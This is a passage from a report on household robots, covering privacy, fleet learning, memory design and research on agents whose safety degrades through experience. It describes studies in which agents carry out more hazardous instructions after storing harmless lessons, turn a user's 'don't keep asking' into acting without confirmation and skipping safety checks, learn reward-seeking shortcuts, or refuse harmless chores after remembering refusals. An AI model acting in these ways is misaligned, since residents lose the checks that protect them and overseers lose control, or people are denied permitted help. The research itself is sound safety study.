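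1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms the robot may not enter. Smartmania points out that blurring a face leaves everything else visible, including letters on a table. Keeping the robot out of a room, such as a bathroom, gives stronger protection, but it also means the robot cannot clean there.

Tau says it does not use facial recognition or match faces across visits, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. A person who sees the images could still identify someone from an address, a medicine bottle and a family photo.

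A resident may also agree to let someone help the robot without agreeing to let the company use the video for training. For example, they may be happy for someone to watch for ten minutes while the robot frees a jammed drawer, but may not want the company to keep the video for years. 1X says sharing data for training is optional and that NEO works without it.

### Little is known about accidents

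Little has been established about injuries, damage or recalls involving household humanoids. The known mishaps are minor. NEO nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher in the press test, and a Tesla robot collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its remote operator apparently disconnected. Neither report mentions an injury.

Both cases concern balance, which a soft body only partly addresses. NEO's synthetic tendons limit how hard it can push by accident, but it still weighs 30 kg and could seriously hurt a toddler if it fell on one. The Tesla case also suggests that a remotely operated robot needs to stay upright, or lower itself safely, when the connection drops.

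The lack of known injuries would be stronger evidence of safety if these robots had worked more hours in homes. If robots run for a total of n hours without an injury, we can rule out only injury rates above about 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. After 3,000 hours without an injury, the true rate could still be one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a robot working two hours a day would cause an injury about every 16 months.

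The 56% result in Figure's test does not show how often the robot did something dangerous, because the 183 failures include missed time limits and untidy beds as well as safety interventions.

### How a fleet learns

Tau and 1X each hope to use their robots' work in many homes to improve a single model. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, describes this process for its factory robot, AIR. A human operator runs the robot from its first shift, and the company records every run. The robot's software learns from the recordings until the robot can do the job alone, typically within a month. The operator stays available for unfamiliar situations, and other robots can use what the first one learned.

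In homes, a full cycle of fleet learning would go like this:

1. Each robot works under its current policy or a remote operator, and records its camera images, joint positions and movements.
2. The company collects the recordings that it has permission to use, removes poor ones and marks which attempts succeeded.
3. It trains one new model on the combined data.
4. It tests the new model against the old one, including on chores that the old one already did well.
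5. It sends the new model to a few robots, watches for problems, and then sends it to the rest.
6. Failures under the new model become data for the next cycle.

The fleet's main advantage is that it gathers more experience. If each robot did ten chores a day, 10,000 robots would do 100,000 chores a day, which would take one robot 27 years. A problem that occurs once in 10,000 chores would come up about ten times a day across the fleet, but once in nearly three years in a single home.

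A robot that learns alone can still adapt to a problem specific to its home faster than one that relies on fleet updates. If a cupboard door sticks, a local update could take effect after a few attempts. A fleet update might arrive weeks later and not help, because one sticky door barely affects the average over 10,000 homes.

Local learning is also better for privacy if the recordings and the training stay on the robot. Fleet learning normally requires images or other records to leave the home. A local system loses this advantage if it needs a remote expert to demonstrate the chore or judge the result.

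Robots are easier to test when the whole fleet shares a model, because the manufacturer has only one new model to check. If 10,000 robots each learn separately, there are 10,000 policies to check, and each one changes again the next day. Automated tests could cover some common skills, but the manufacturer would not have a replica of each robot's kitchen to test it in.

A bad update does more damage when it goes to a whole fleet than to a single robot. Suppose a new model handles plates better but drops one extra glass per 1,000 chores. At ten chores a day, a robot in one home would break an extra glass about every 100 days, and the residents might never connect it with the update. Across 10,000 homes, the update would break 100 extra glasses a day. The company might spot the pattern and order a rollback on the first day, but by then many households would already have had a glass broken.

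Releasing the new model gradually reduces the damage but takes time. If 100 robots received it first, they would do 1,000 chores a day in total. By the same calculation as for injuries, the company would need about 3,000 chores, or three days, for a 95% chance of seeing the new fault once. It would need longer to distinguish the extra broken glass from ordinary accidents, and a fault that appeared only in homes with glass-fronted cupboards might not show up in the first group.

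When each robot learns separately, a bad update affects only one home, unless the learning method itself is flawed. With a flawed method, thousands of robots could each learn to slam doors, for example, and there would be no central release to roll back.

A company could combine the two by giving each robot a small local add-on to a shared model. But the add-on learns to correct one particular version of that model. If an updated shared model already handles the sticky door, the old local correction might make the robot pull twice as hard. The manufacturer would have to test the new model together with the old add-on, or delete the add-on and let the robot learn again.

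### Could a good enough fixed model make learning at home unnecessary?

Figure's result is some of the best evidence for fixed general models, because pretraining on human behaviour raised success almost sevenfold in homes where the robot had never practised. Physical Intelligence also argued, in presenting its model π0.5, that robots for messy places need to generalise well and that many impressive demonstrations relied on data from the test scene. A robot that works in any home can start on the day it arrives, and every customer gets a version that the manufacturer has tested.

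Figure also has some evidence that more data will help. It trained models of the same size on one, two, four and eight portions of Index, and their errors in predicting movements fell with each doubling. A forecast based on the smaller runs missed the largest run's error by only 0.54% of the whole range. But these results measure how closely a model predicts movements, so they do not show how much data would raise success from 56% to 99%. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that Figure does not consider general humanoid robotics solved.

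However, Nikolai Ensslen, a roboticist quoted by 极客公园, concludes from the same data that Figure's imitation learning does not generalise. Ensslen defines generalisation as working in a new place every time, and the robot failed 44% of the time. That definition is too strict to be useful here, because it treats a 56% success rate the same as an 8% one. Some of what the robot learned clearly carried over to new homes, though not enough for a family to rely on it.

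A fixed model that can handle any home should be able to handle the same home after the furniture changes, since a living room with a new sofa is just another unfamiliar room. This weakens the usual objection to fixed models, which is that homes and robots' bodies keep changing. Wear in the robot's joints is a harder case, but a manufacturer could include worn joints in the training, or detect the wear and replace the part, without letting the model learn at home.

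A fixed policy can also adapt for a short time. 极客公园 reports that GPT-6 changed some roboticists' expectations because it can work out an unfamiliar task from context, try something, and correct itself from the result. A robot built on such a model might work out how to open a sticky cupboard without changing any weights. It would have to work out the solution again the next day unless it had kept a record.

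The strongest reason for a robot to learn in the home is that some of the information it needs exists only there. It can learn from millions of hours of video how people usually put away mugs, but not that a particular family keeps the blue one by the kettle. A resident has to tell the robot this, or the robot has to notice it, and the robot then has to remember it. A written note may be enough for that, without any change to the policy the manufacturer tested.

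It is less clear whether learning in the home would help with repeated physical failures. If a robot fails at a chore half the time in every home, the manufacturer probably needs a better general model. If it nearly always succeeds in half the homes and nearly always fails in the others, a little practice in the difficult homes could help a great deal. Distinguishing these cases would require repeated tests in the same homes over several months, comparing a robot that learns there with one that doesn't. Figure made too few visits to each home to do that, and Tau's operators would hide the difference by doing the difficult parts themselves.

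## A home robot's memory when the residents' routine changes

A written note can tell a robot that the blue mug belongs by the kettle, but households change their habits and later change them back. A student comes home every summer, or someone catches flu twice in one winter. If the robot overwrites its note each time, it has to learn the same routine again whenever that routine returns. Wang and Srivastava (2026), of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared several kinds of memory on this problem in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*

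### Looking for a glass in a simulated home

Each simulated household had two or three residents, eight or nine rooms, and 76 to 104 objects. For 13 days everyone followed a normal routine. Then one resident fell ill and stayed home for ten days, which changed where that person's things tended to be. For example, a glass that was usually in the kitchen was more often on the bedroom nightstand. On day 24 the household returned to its normal routine. In a longer version of the experiment, the same resident fell ill again on day 32. The robot was not told about either illness.

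The robot learned through a daily loop:

1. It receives a question about where an object is.
2. It looks in one room, and in up to two more if the object isn't there.
3. In each room it records every object, with its exact spot and the time, and the names of any residents present. Each record of an object is a sighting.
4. At night, in some versions, a language model reads the day's sightings and revises its written notes about the household.
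5. The next day, the robot uses its notes, its sightings or both to decide where to look first.

Wang and Srivastava compared five kinds of memory. The simplest uses no language model. It lists every room where the robot has seen each object, most recent first, and the robot searches in that order. Two other memories give the language model only its own notes. One, the claim store, attaches a condition to each note, such as a time of day. The other, a playbook adapted from a published method called ACE, adds, rewrites and merges notes. The last two let the language model read up to 40 recent sightings of the object when it chooses a room, one with notes and one without.

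| Memory | First room right | Found within three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings and notes | 85.6% | 96.6% |
| Sightings only | 85.2% | 95.9% |
| Simple list of rooms | 82.1% | 95.0% |
| Notes only (claim store) | 77.0% | 86.9% |
| Notes only (playbook) | 76.0% | 85.3% |

These figures come from ten households and 2,480 questions per method. The notes helped, since the claim store scored 23.5 points lower when the model could not read them. But the simple list beat both kinds of notes in every household, and adding notes to the sightings made no measurable difference. The gaps among the top three methods are too small to be reliable.

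The list leads partly because it changes after every room the robot looks in, while the notes change only at night. When Wang and Srivastava updated the list only at night too, it did no better than the claim store at picking the first room. Old sightings also helped. In a rerun of the claim store, letting the model read that day's sightings raised its score from 75.8% to 79.9%, and adding all the earlier ones raised it to 84.1%.

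The language model was most useful after a wrong first guess. On the first day of the illness, the model with sightings and notes found the moved objects within three rooms 57% of the time, compared with 24% for the simple list.

### When the illness came back

If a robot's memory kept something from the first illness, its accuracy should fall less in the second. The next table shows how many percentage points first-room accuracy fell on the first day of each illness, compared with the four days before. It covers only objects that changed rooms, in three households.

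| Memory | First illness | Second illness | Second illness, with the first deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list of rooms | 59 | 31 | 61 |
| Sightings only | 47 | 25 | 33 |
| Sightings and notes | 57 | 29 | 45 |
| Notes only (claim store) | 51 | 48 | not tested |
| Notes only (playbook) | 66 | 63 | not tested |

With the sightings available, the drop was about half as large the second time. With notes alone it hardly changed.

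With the simple list, the robot can do this without understanding illness. Suppose that after the first recovery the glass's list reads "kitchen, bedroom, dining room". On day 32 the robot looks in the kitchen first, then finds the glass in the bedroom. The bedroom moves to the top of the list, so the next search that day starts there. This probably also explains why the list showed no improvement in the second illness when it changed only at night. The robot could still find the glass on its second look, but an hour later it would start in the kitchen again.

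To check that the gain came from the first illness, Wang and Srivastava reran the experiment and deleted every sighting from days 14 to 23 as it arrived, though the robot still searched on those days. The simple list lost its entire gain. The two language-model methods seemed to lose part of theirs, but the change was smaller than the margin of error.

The evidence for this result is thin. It comes from three simulated households, with only 4 to 11 relevant questions in each on the first day of the second illness, and the same person had the same kind of illness both times. One language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote all the notes with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and a stronger model might write better ones. The simulated robot recognised every object. A real robot would misidentify some, and if it used the simple list, it would then go to rooms where the glass had never been.

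### The glass on the nightstand

The notes changed during the first illness but did not preserve what the model had learned from it. One note in the claim store was updated when the sick resident's glass moved to the bedroom and again when it moved back. A week after the recovery, the note no longer mentioned the bedroom, and its condition was "always".

This was typical. At that point, the three note-writing methods had stored 426 notes that placed an object where it had gone during the illness. Of these, 238 applied at a time of day and 133 applied "always". None included the fact that someone had been ill. A time of day is a poor substitute for the cause, because a note that applies in the afternoon will still apply every afternoon after the person recovers.

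The model could reason about the cause of a change in routine when someone supplied it. In eight runs, Wang and Srivastava told it the night before the illness that a resident was unwell and staying home. It wrote a prediction each time, and for 47 of the next day's 59 questions about that person's moved objects, the correct answer was in a room it had named. In the best run, this was true of all 11 questions. But the following night, after processing an observation that the resident, Tomas, had been in the office once, the model discarded the explanation that he was unwell. In the same update, it recorded his glass on the bedroom nightstand from 08:07 to 15:12, which never happened in his normal routine.

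The model eventually dropped the cause in seven of the eight runs. In some of these, the note may have been out of date because the illness had already ended. Marking the illness as finished would still have been better than removing the note, because the robot could then have used it on day 32. If a resident tells a robot "I'm ill this week", the robot may therefore have no record of this the next time.

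### How rewriting damages a memory

Language models can make their notes worse by repeatedly revising them, even when nothing in the world changes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied software agents that solve puzzles, shop online and do chores in text-based games. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

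To find out which step caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do to its notes. These results come from a larger set of puzzles.

| What the model could do | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
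| Write no notes and read the raw records | 76.6% |

Rewriting notes did more damage than any other step. Old notes also biased new ones, and the model lost some information the first time it summarised anything. Deleting notes helped, which suggests that a home robot should discard a stale note and write a new one instead of repeatedly editing the old one.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models merge experiences that do not belong together, and that they can drop the conditions under which a lesson holds, as happened with the note about the glass.

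More capable models had the same problem to different degrees. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, its accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so its memory still helped. Raw records have a limit too, because a robot cannot read years of them before every decision.

### Summaries that work for fifteen minutes

Summaries can do better than fuller records within a single task. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, gave Physical Intelligence's robots two kinds of memory. The part of the policy that controls movement sees up to 54 seconds of recent video. A slower part chooses the next step and keeps a running summary in words:

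(l′, m′) = π(o, m, g)

The inputs are the current camera view, o, the summary so far, m, and the whole task, g, such as cleaning the kitchen. The output is the next step, l′, and a new summary, m′. After the robot puts away three bowls of different colours, the summary might mention only three bowls and the cabinet.

With both memories, the robots could handle tasks that required up to 15 minutes of memory. The video memory also helped them recover from mistakes. When a fridge door would not open from one side, the robot tried the other side instead of repeating the same pull.

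The compressed summary worked much better than a list of every step the robot had attempted. In the training demonstrations, people usually did each step once. If a robot fails three times to pick up a bowl, its list will contain "pick up bowl" three times, which is unlike anything in its training. The summary avoids this problem because it stays the same until the robot succeeds.

This conflicts less with the household experiment than it seems to. Torne and colleagues compared summaries with a list of steps, not with a searchable record of where things were. Their robot also knows its goal, so it can judge which details matter. The colours of the bowls do not matter for cleaning the kitchen, but if someone asks for the green bowl the next day, the summary will not show whether it was one of the three. Torne and colleagues leave memory lasting weeks or months to future work.

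Physical Intelligence considers it infeasible for a model to hold hours of video while it works. Written records of what a robot has seen take up far less space. Wang and Srivastava's robot stored less than 75 kilobytes of them a day, or about 27 megabytes a year. A robot therefore doesn't need to delete old records to save space, though privacy may be a reason to delete them.

### A record that explains the robot and exposes the household

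Suppose a resident asks why the robot went into the bedroom. With the simple list, the robot can point to a sighting of the glass on the nightstand at a certain time. If the sighting is wrong, the resident can delete it and work out where the robot will look next. A language model that uses the sightings is harder to predict, but the resident can still check them. If the robot relies on a note with the word "always" instead, the resident can't trace the mistake to its source.

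*Learning to Live* (2026), by a team at the robot maker AgiBot, shows how useful such evidence can be. The team processed 24 hours of video from a robot in an office and kept 1,296 images, along with written records linked to them. A language model then answered six questions about the day, three times each, and scored 29.5 out of 30. Asked who owned two cups left in a meeting room, it went back to earlier images and matched one cup to the person who had brought it. The other cup had been there before anyone arrived, so in most runs the model did not name an owner.

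The same memory showed who arrived first, who carried off a cushion, and that someone had visited briefly at 06:56. In a home, it could show one partner when the other came in and who was with them. Even without images, a list that puts Tomas, his laptop and his glass in the bedroom all day reveals that he is probably ill, and the robot needs that same pattern to find the glass. *MEMORA* (2026), which builds robot memories from first-person kitchen videos, warns that someone could use this kind of long-term memory for surveillance. The log also lasts much longer than a remote operator's view through the cameras.

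People differ in how much they worry about privacy with a home robot. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 American adults about social robots for the home. About half worried that a shared robot might leak their data to others in the household, and a few expected to be able to review and delete what it had stored. Families who hosted a robot for *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) were not very concerned, partly because it stayed in a set area and seemed no worse than their other smart devices. But that robot mainly gave reminders about family routines, and one parent still switched on its privacy mode while working with clients' information.

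Storing summaries instead of full records offers some protection against the extraction of private information. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid secret codes in chatbots' conversation histories and then tried to extract them. With Google's Gemma 3 model, they recovered 73% of the codes when the chatbot kept full records and 29% when it kept only key facts. The chatbot's ability to use what it knew about the person fell by only about five points. Summaries might include a diagnosis more often than a random code, so the benefit in a home could be smaller.

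Summaries also make deletion harder. When Chen and colleagues deleted only the original record, they could still recover the secret from the summary about 20% of the time. Deletion worked when they deleted the summaries too. A robot that keeps both sightings and notes would therefore need to track which notes came from which sightings.

A compromise is to let residents teach the robot what to keep. In *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology discards old memories unless a language model judges them relevant under a set of written rules. When someone asks about a forgotten event, their feedback changes the rules, which people can also read and correct. The method made the memory 45% smaller. Forgetting at first roughly halved the number of correct answers, but feedback recovered much of the loss. However, the robot may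 lose a rare routine before anyone asks about it. Its "forgotten" entries also keep a time range and a one-line summary, so the event is not fully erased.

Real deletion makes the robot perform worse when an old routine returns, an effect the household experiment measures. If Tomas asks the robot to erase the ten days of his illness, the simple list does as badly in the next illness as it did in the first. A time limit has a similar effect. Keeping sightings for 30 days would preserve them through the eight healthy days between the two simulated illnesses, but not through the nine months before a student comes home again.

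The choice is harder when several people share the home. Tomas may want those ten days erased while his partner wants the robot to keep finding things, and Bärmann and colleagues have not worked out how their robot should handle such conflicts. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) points out that consent is rarely settled for good, because relatives visit, care staff change, and a resident's memory or judgement may decline. If a robot keeps sightings for years, some of the people in them may no longer remember agreeing to it.

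## Household agents that become less safe through harmless experience

A robot's memory can affect which instructions it carries out. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this with seven language models that planned chores in a simulated home. After storing lessons from harmless chores only, all seven carried out more harmful instructions than before.

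### Harmless chores, then harmful instructions

Each agent in this experiment is a language model that reads a room description and a goal, such as putting a heated glass in a cabinet, and writes a list of steps for a simulated robot. The tasks come from SafeAgentBench, a collection of household instructions. The agents gathered experience from 269 harmless tasks and were then given 269 hazardous ones, such as lighting a candle and putting it in a cabinet.

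For each new task, the agent retrieves the three most relevant lessons from its memory and reads them along with the task:

y = π([x; M(x)])

Here x is the task, M(x) is the set of retrieved lessons, π is the language model and y is its plan. The model's weights never change, so any lasting change in behaviour has to come from the lessons. Zhao and colleagues measured safety as the share of hazardous instructions that the agent carried out, as judged by GPT-4o.

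They tried two kinds of memory. A fixed memory stores reusable routines made from the harmless chores before the test, and then stays the same. A growing memory gains new lessons after each chore that the agent can use on the next one. The table shows the results with the fixed memory, and its last column converts the percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Model | Carried out before | Carried out after | Extra hazardous tasks, out of 269 |
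|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 29.0% | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 39.0% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 36.4% | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 28.6% | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 27.9% | 21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.4% | 29.0% | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 15 |

A rise in all seven models is harder to attribute to chance than a rise of nine tasks alone, especially as the same seven also became less safe on two sets of web-browsing tasks.

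The researchers repeated the hazard test after every 20 chores as the memory grew. The rate rose early, levelled off, and never returned to its starting point. A robot given ten chores a day would finish 269 in about four weeks, so most of the increase could happen in the first days or weeks. In a longer test on web tasks, one model's rate rose from about 52% to just over 55% across more than 800 steps.

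### Lessons about finishing a task

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline in safety to the content of the lessons. Lessons from harmless chores describe how to get things done, because such chores never give the agent a reason to decline. For the candle task, one agent retrieved sensible advice to activate key components, locate objects before moving them, and break a task into steps. It cited all three lessons in its plan to light the candle and put it in the cabinet.

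Three annotators examined the cases in which retrieved lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, the most common cause for most models was a lesson that was harmless where the agent learned it but dangerous elsewhere, such as how to light something. Other cases came from general procedures, such as opening one thing and then acting on another. But in 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model, the lesson had mainly helped the agent write its plan in the required format.

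Those last cases look more like gains in competence than lost caution, because the agent's earlier plan had been unusable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents in SafeAgentBench's original tests rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. An agent that carries out a fifth of such instructions is therefore probably not refusing most of the rest, and many of its plans may fail instead. The distinction matters to manufacturers because every improvement in a robot's skill could make it more dangerous if it has never learned to refuse.

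The extra text could also have made the agents less safe, since language models often do worse with longer prompts. To test this, the researchers removed the lessons and padded the agent's standing instructions to the same length. GPT-4o carried out 21.2% of hazardous instructions originally, 27.9% with lessons from the growing memory, and 23.4% with padding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 30.1%, 36.8% and 26.8%. The other three models in this check were also much safer with padding than with lessons. In a household test, Qwen3-14B was consistently less safe when it retrieved seven or nine lessons than when it retrieved one or three.

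The agent's standing instructions probably made refusal less likely from the start. They limited its response to a list of steps and required it to try even if the items it needed seemed to be missing. The instructions were the same before and after the chores, so they cannot explain the rise. Still, an agent with explicit permission to decline might have stayed safer.

### Adding refusals to the memory

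People will sometimes give a household robot harmful instructions, perhaps because a child wants to see what happens. Zhao and colleagues therefore added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the growing memory. In one version the agent had refused all the tasks, in another it had carried them all out, and in a third it had refused some and carried out others.

Memories of carrying out harmful tasks raised the rate further, so one bad decision could make another more likely. Memories of refusing kept the rate down, but the agents then succeeded at fewer harmless chores, apparently because they had begun to refuse those too. A robot that remembered refusing to put a lit candle in a cabinet might also refuse to light the candles on a birthday cake. The mixed memory fell between the two on both measures in the household tests.

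This trade-off may come partly from the way the memory works. The agent retrieves a refusal of a task that resembles the new one, for example because both involve a candle, but it still has to work out whether the dangerous part is the same. Including the reason for the refusal ("a flame in a closed wooden space can start a fire") might help, but the experiment did not compare refusals with and without reasons.

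### Newer models and broader permissions

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are now old models. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) found that better language models improved planning but barely improved safety awareness. Tests on models from 2026 suggest that harmless experience still makes agents less safe, though the agents in these tests also learned from what a user had told them.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent received a request with much higher stakes, and if it looked around, it would find a reason to check with the user first.

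Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost always checked before acting when they had no note. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking in 79% of everyday-life scenarios and Opus 4.7 in 58%, although both had learned the habit from coding. The notes also led them to skip safety checks they could have run without bothering anyone.

The agents had usually turned permission for one job into a general rule. Liang and colleagues describe the error in terms of scope. Suppose that acting without asking is fine in one situation, c₀, and harmful in every other. If the note keeps the condition, an agent that follows it exactly does no harm. If the note drops the condition, the share of harmful actions rises from zero to

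P(x ≠ c₀)

which is the probability that a new situation x is not the original one. Suppose a resident tells a robot not to ask before throwing out wilted flowers, and the robot's note says only "throw things out without asking". If 5% of the things it clears away are something else that it should ask about, such as unopened post, it will make a mistake 5% of the time.

As in the search for the glass, the original record usually worked better than the model's summary. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases when they read the full transcript of the earlier session, depending on the model and type of task, compared with 35% to 81% when they read notes. Even an accurate record can therefore lead an agent to act unsafely if the agent reads too much into it.

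These results do not show how often such failures would happen in normal use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke them. The user had also asked for fewer questions, which no one did in Zhao's experiment. But people who live with a robot will certainly make such requests.

A home can also become more hazardous while a robot's memory grows, so it is hard to tell which has made the robot less safe. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied an office assistant that answered emails from a real company archive. Its violations, such as leaking private information, increased over time, but so did those of an assistant with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive. The study then gave the assistant the same set of requests using copies of its memory saved on different dates. Violations due to memory still rose as harmless records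 accumulated. A similar test could separate the effect of a home robot's memory from that of changes in the home, such as a new baby.

### Drift in the model, the tools and the workflow

A learning agent can also become less cautious through changes outside its memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied software agents that changed themselves in four ways: by retraining the model, adding memories, writing tools, and rearranging the steps of their work. They called the harmful side effects "misevolution".

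The largest drop in refusals came from memory. A coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but 54.4% after it had stored strategies from ordinary programming tasks. Telling it to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

Memory can also cause an agent's safety to decline suddenly. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. A home robot could learn a similar rule if a child praised it for handing over sweets.

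Retraining caused a more gradual decline in safety. Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe as training went on, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. One computer-operating agent refused harmful instructions before this training but carried them out afterwards. Extra safety training helped another model only slightly, raising its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before retraining.

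Agents also reused their own tools carelessly. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a small program for a harmless job and then use it where security mattered. On average, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. There was no earlier score for comparison, so this shows a risk in reusing tools but not a decline in safety. A household robot might similarly save a routine for emptying cups into the sink and later use it on a cup of hot fat.

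The change to the workflow seemed the most harmless. A program rearranged a coding agent's steps to improve its test scores, and the resulting workflow had the agent write three answers and combine them into one. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request is usually more harmful. Adding a safety reminder to that step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%. A robot that compared several plans and chose the most complete one could have the same fault.

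Every remedy that Shao and colleagues tested left a large part of the problem unsolved. Later research has not settled how to repair such agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed several hundred papers and found little evidence on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again.

### What researchers have tested on real robots

No known experiment has shown a physical household robot becoming less safe through its own harmless experience, or ruled this out. Zhao's agents wrote plans for a simulator, and Shao's had no bodies. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* used real-world robot data but measured the loss of skills, not of safe behaviour. Experiments on real robot arms have instead shown how often robots refuse harmful instructions in the first place, and how training on harmless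 tasks affects a robot that has never learned to refuse.

Current language models refuse harmful requests far less often when they control a robot than when they answer in text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on harmful tasks for a two-armed robot. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner, which could make the can explode. The models refused 72% of the requests in text, but only 18% of the 612 trials in which they directed the robot's grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none of its trials on the real robot.

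The systems in that experiment did not learn, so it could not show whether experience makes a robot less safe. It does suggest that some home robots would have little caution to begin with, and that a manufacturer could not detect a decline in caution by questioning the robot's language model in a chat window.

Vision-language-action models start out even less likely to decline harmful tasks, because most of their training contains no examples of declining. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained such models on safe tasks only, such as handing a baby a toy, then tested them on harmful tasks that needed nearly the same movements, such as handing a baby a knife. As training went on, the models got better at both the safe and the harmful tasks.

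In tests on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby and other harmless stand-ins, one of these models succeeded at 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the harmful ones. The researchers then trained it on an equal mix of safe tasks and examples of backing away from harmful ones. After that, it succeeded at 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the harmful ones.

This result is much better than that of Zhao's agents with refusals in their memory, perhaps because the training examples contrasted safe and harmful versions of the same task. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs that were hard to tell apart. The crucial next test would be whether the 0.4% held after the retrained arm did several weeks of harmless chores, but the researchers did not report one. Because the original model had never refused anything, their experiment shows that harmful skill grew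 along with useful skill, not that a safeguard was lost.

Some robot policies will act even when nobody has asked them to. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six simulated robot policies an empty instruction. All six moved in every trial, and five completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials. This is probably because every demonstration in their training begins with an instruction and ends with a finished task. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still from the demonstrations. In a home, a robot like this might start moving after hearing half a sentence from the television.

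Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" did not stop any of the six policies from moving. Jang and colleagues then retrained one policy, replacing about 15% of its instructions with blanks, nonsense or vague phrases and making staying still the correct response to them. The retrained policy no longer completed tasks when given such inputs, and it followed real instructions about as well as before. But it reliably kept the arm in place in only one of three training runs, and it still moved the arm when an instruction was impossible to carry out.

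Robot training may also weaken how well a model represents harm internally. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found that harmful intent was harder to detect inside two families of models after robot training, though they tested only a simulated kitchen.

Teaching a robot to refuse at the start of a task is not enough, because it may notice a danger only after it has begun. Only 12 of the 214 refusals that Sun and colleagues recorded came partway through a task, usually when a camera on the robot's wrist showed an object up close. By then the robot may be holding something, and *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) argues that a robot that abandons a task also needs an alternative action suited to its current state. For example, a robot that stops while carrying a pan of hot oil should not let go or keep holding it over a lit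 burner, so it must have learned to put the pan down safely.

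## Deciding which learned changes a robot may keep

Training a robot to back away from harmful tasks is of little use if the next update undoes it. For each update, someone has to decide whether the robot keeps the new version or the old one. A higher success rate is not enough reason to keep the new version, because a robot can improve on average and still become harder to live with.

Suppose a robot does 100 different chores and always fails at the same 20. The residents know which 20, so they check only those and catch every failure. An update then cuts the failures to 10, but 8 of them are in chores the robot used to do well. The residents still check only the old 20, so they find 2 failures and miss the other 8, which could include a hob left on.

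### A better assistant can make a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues measured this effect in people who worked with a simulated assistant, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), published in full as *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). To explain the problem, they imagine a doctor whose software predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes and keeps trusting it.

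In the experiment, online workers played a game in which they sorted objects into defective and sound ones with help from an assistant called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's verdict, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted every verdict would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

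Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, Marvin now failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players did better than they would have without the update. For another group, Marvin also began to fail on objects it used to get right, and these players did worse than those whose Marvin was never updated.

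The players' results recovered once they had learned the new pattern of errors. A family whose robot changed every week might never have time to learn the pattern. But a resident can usually see a broken plate, while the players could not see for themselves whether an object was defective.

### Counting the successes that survive

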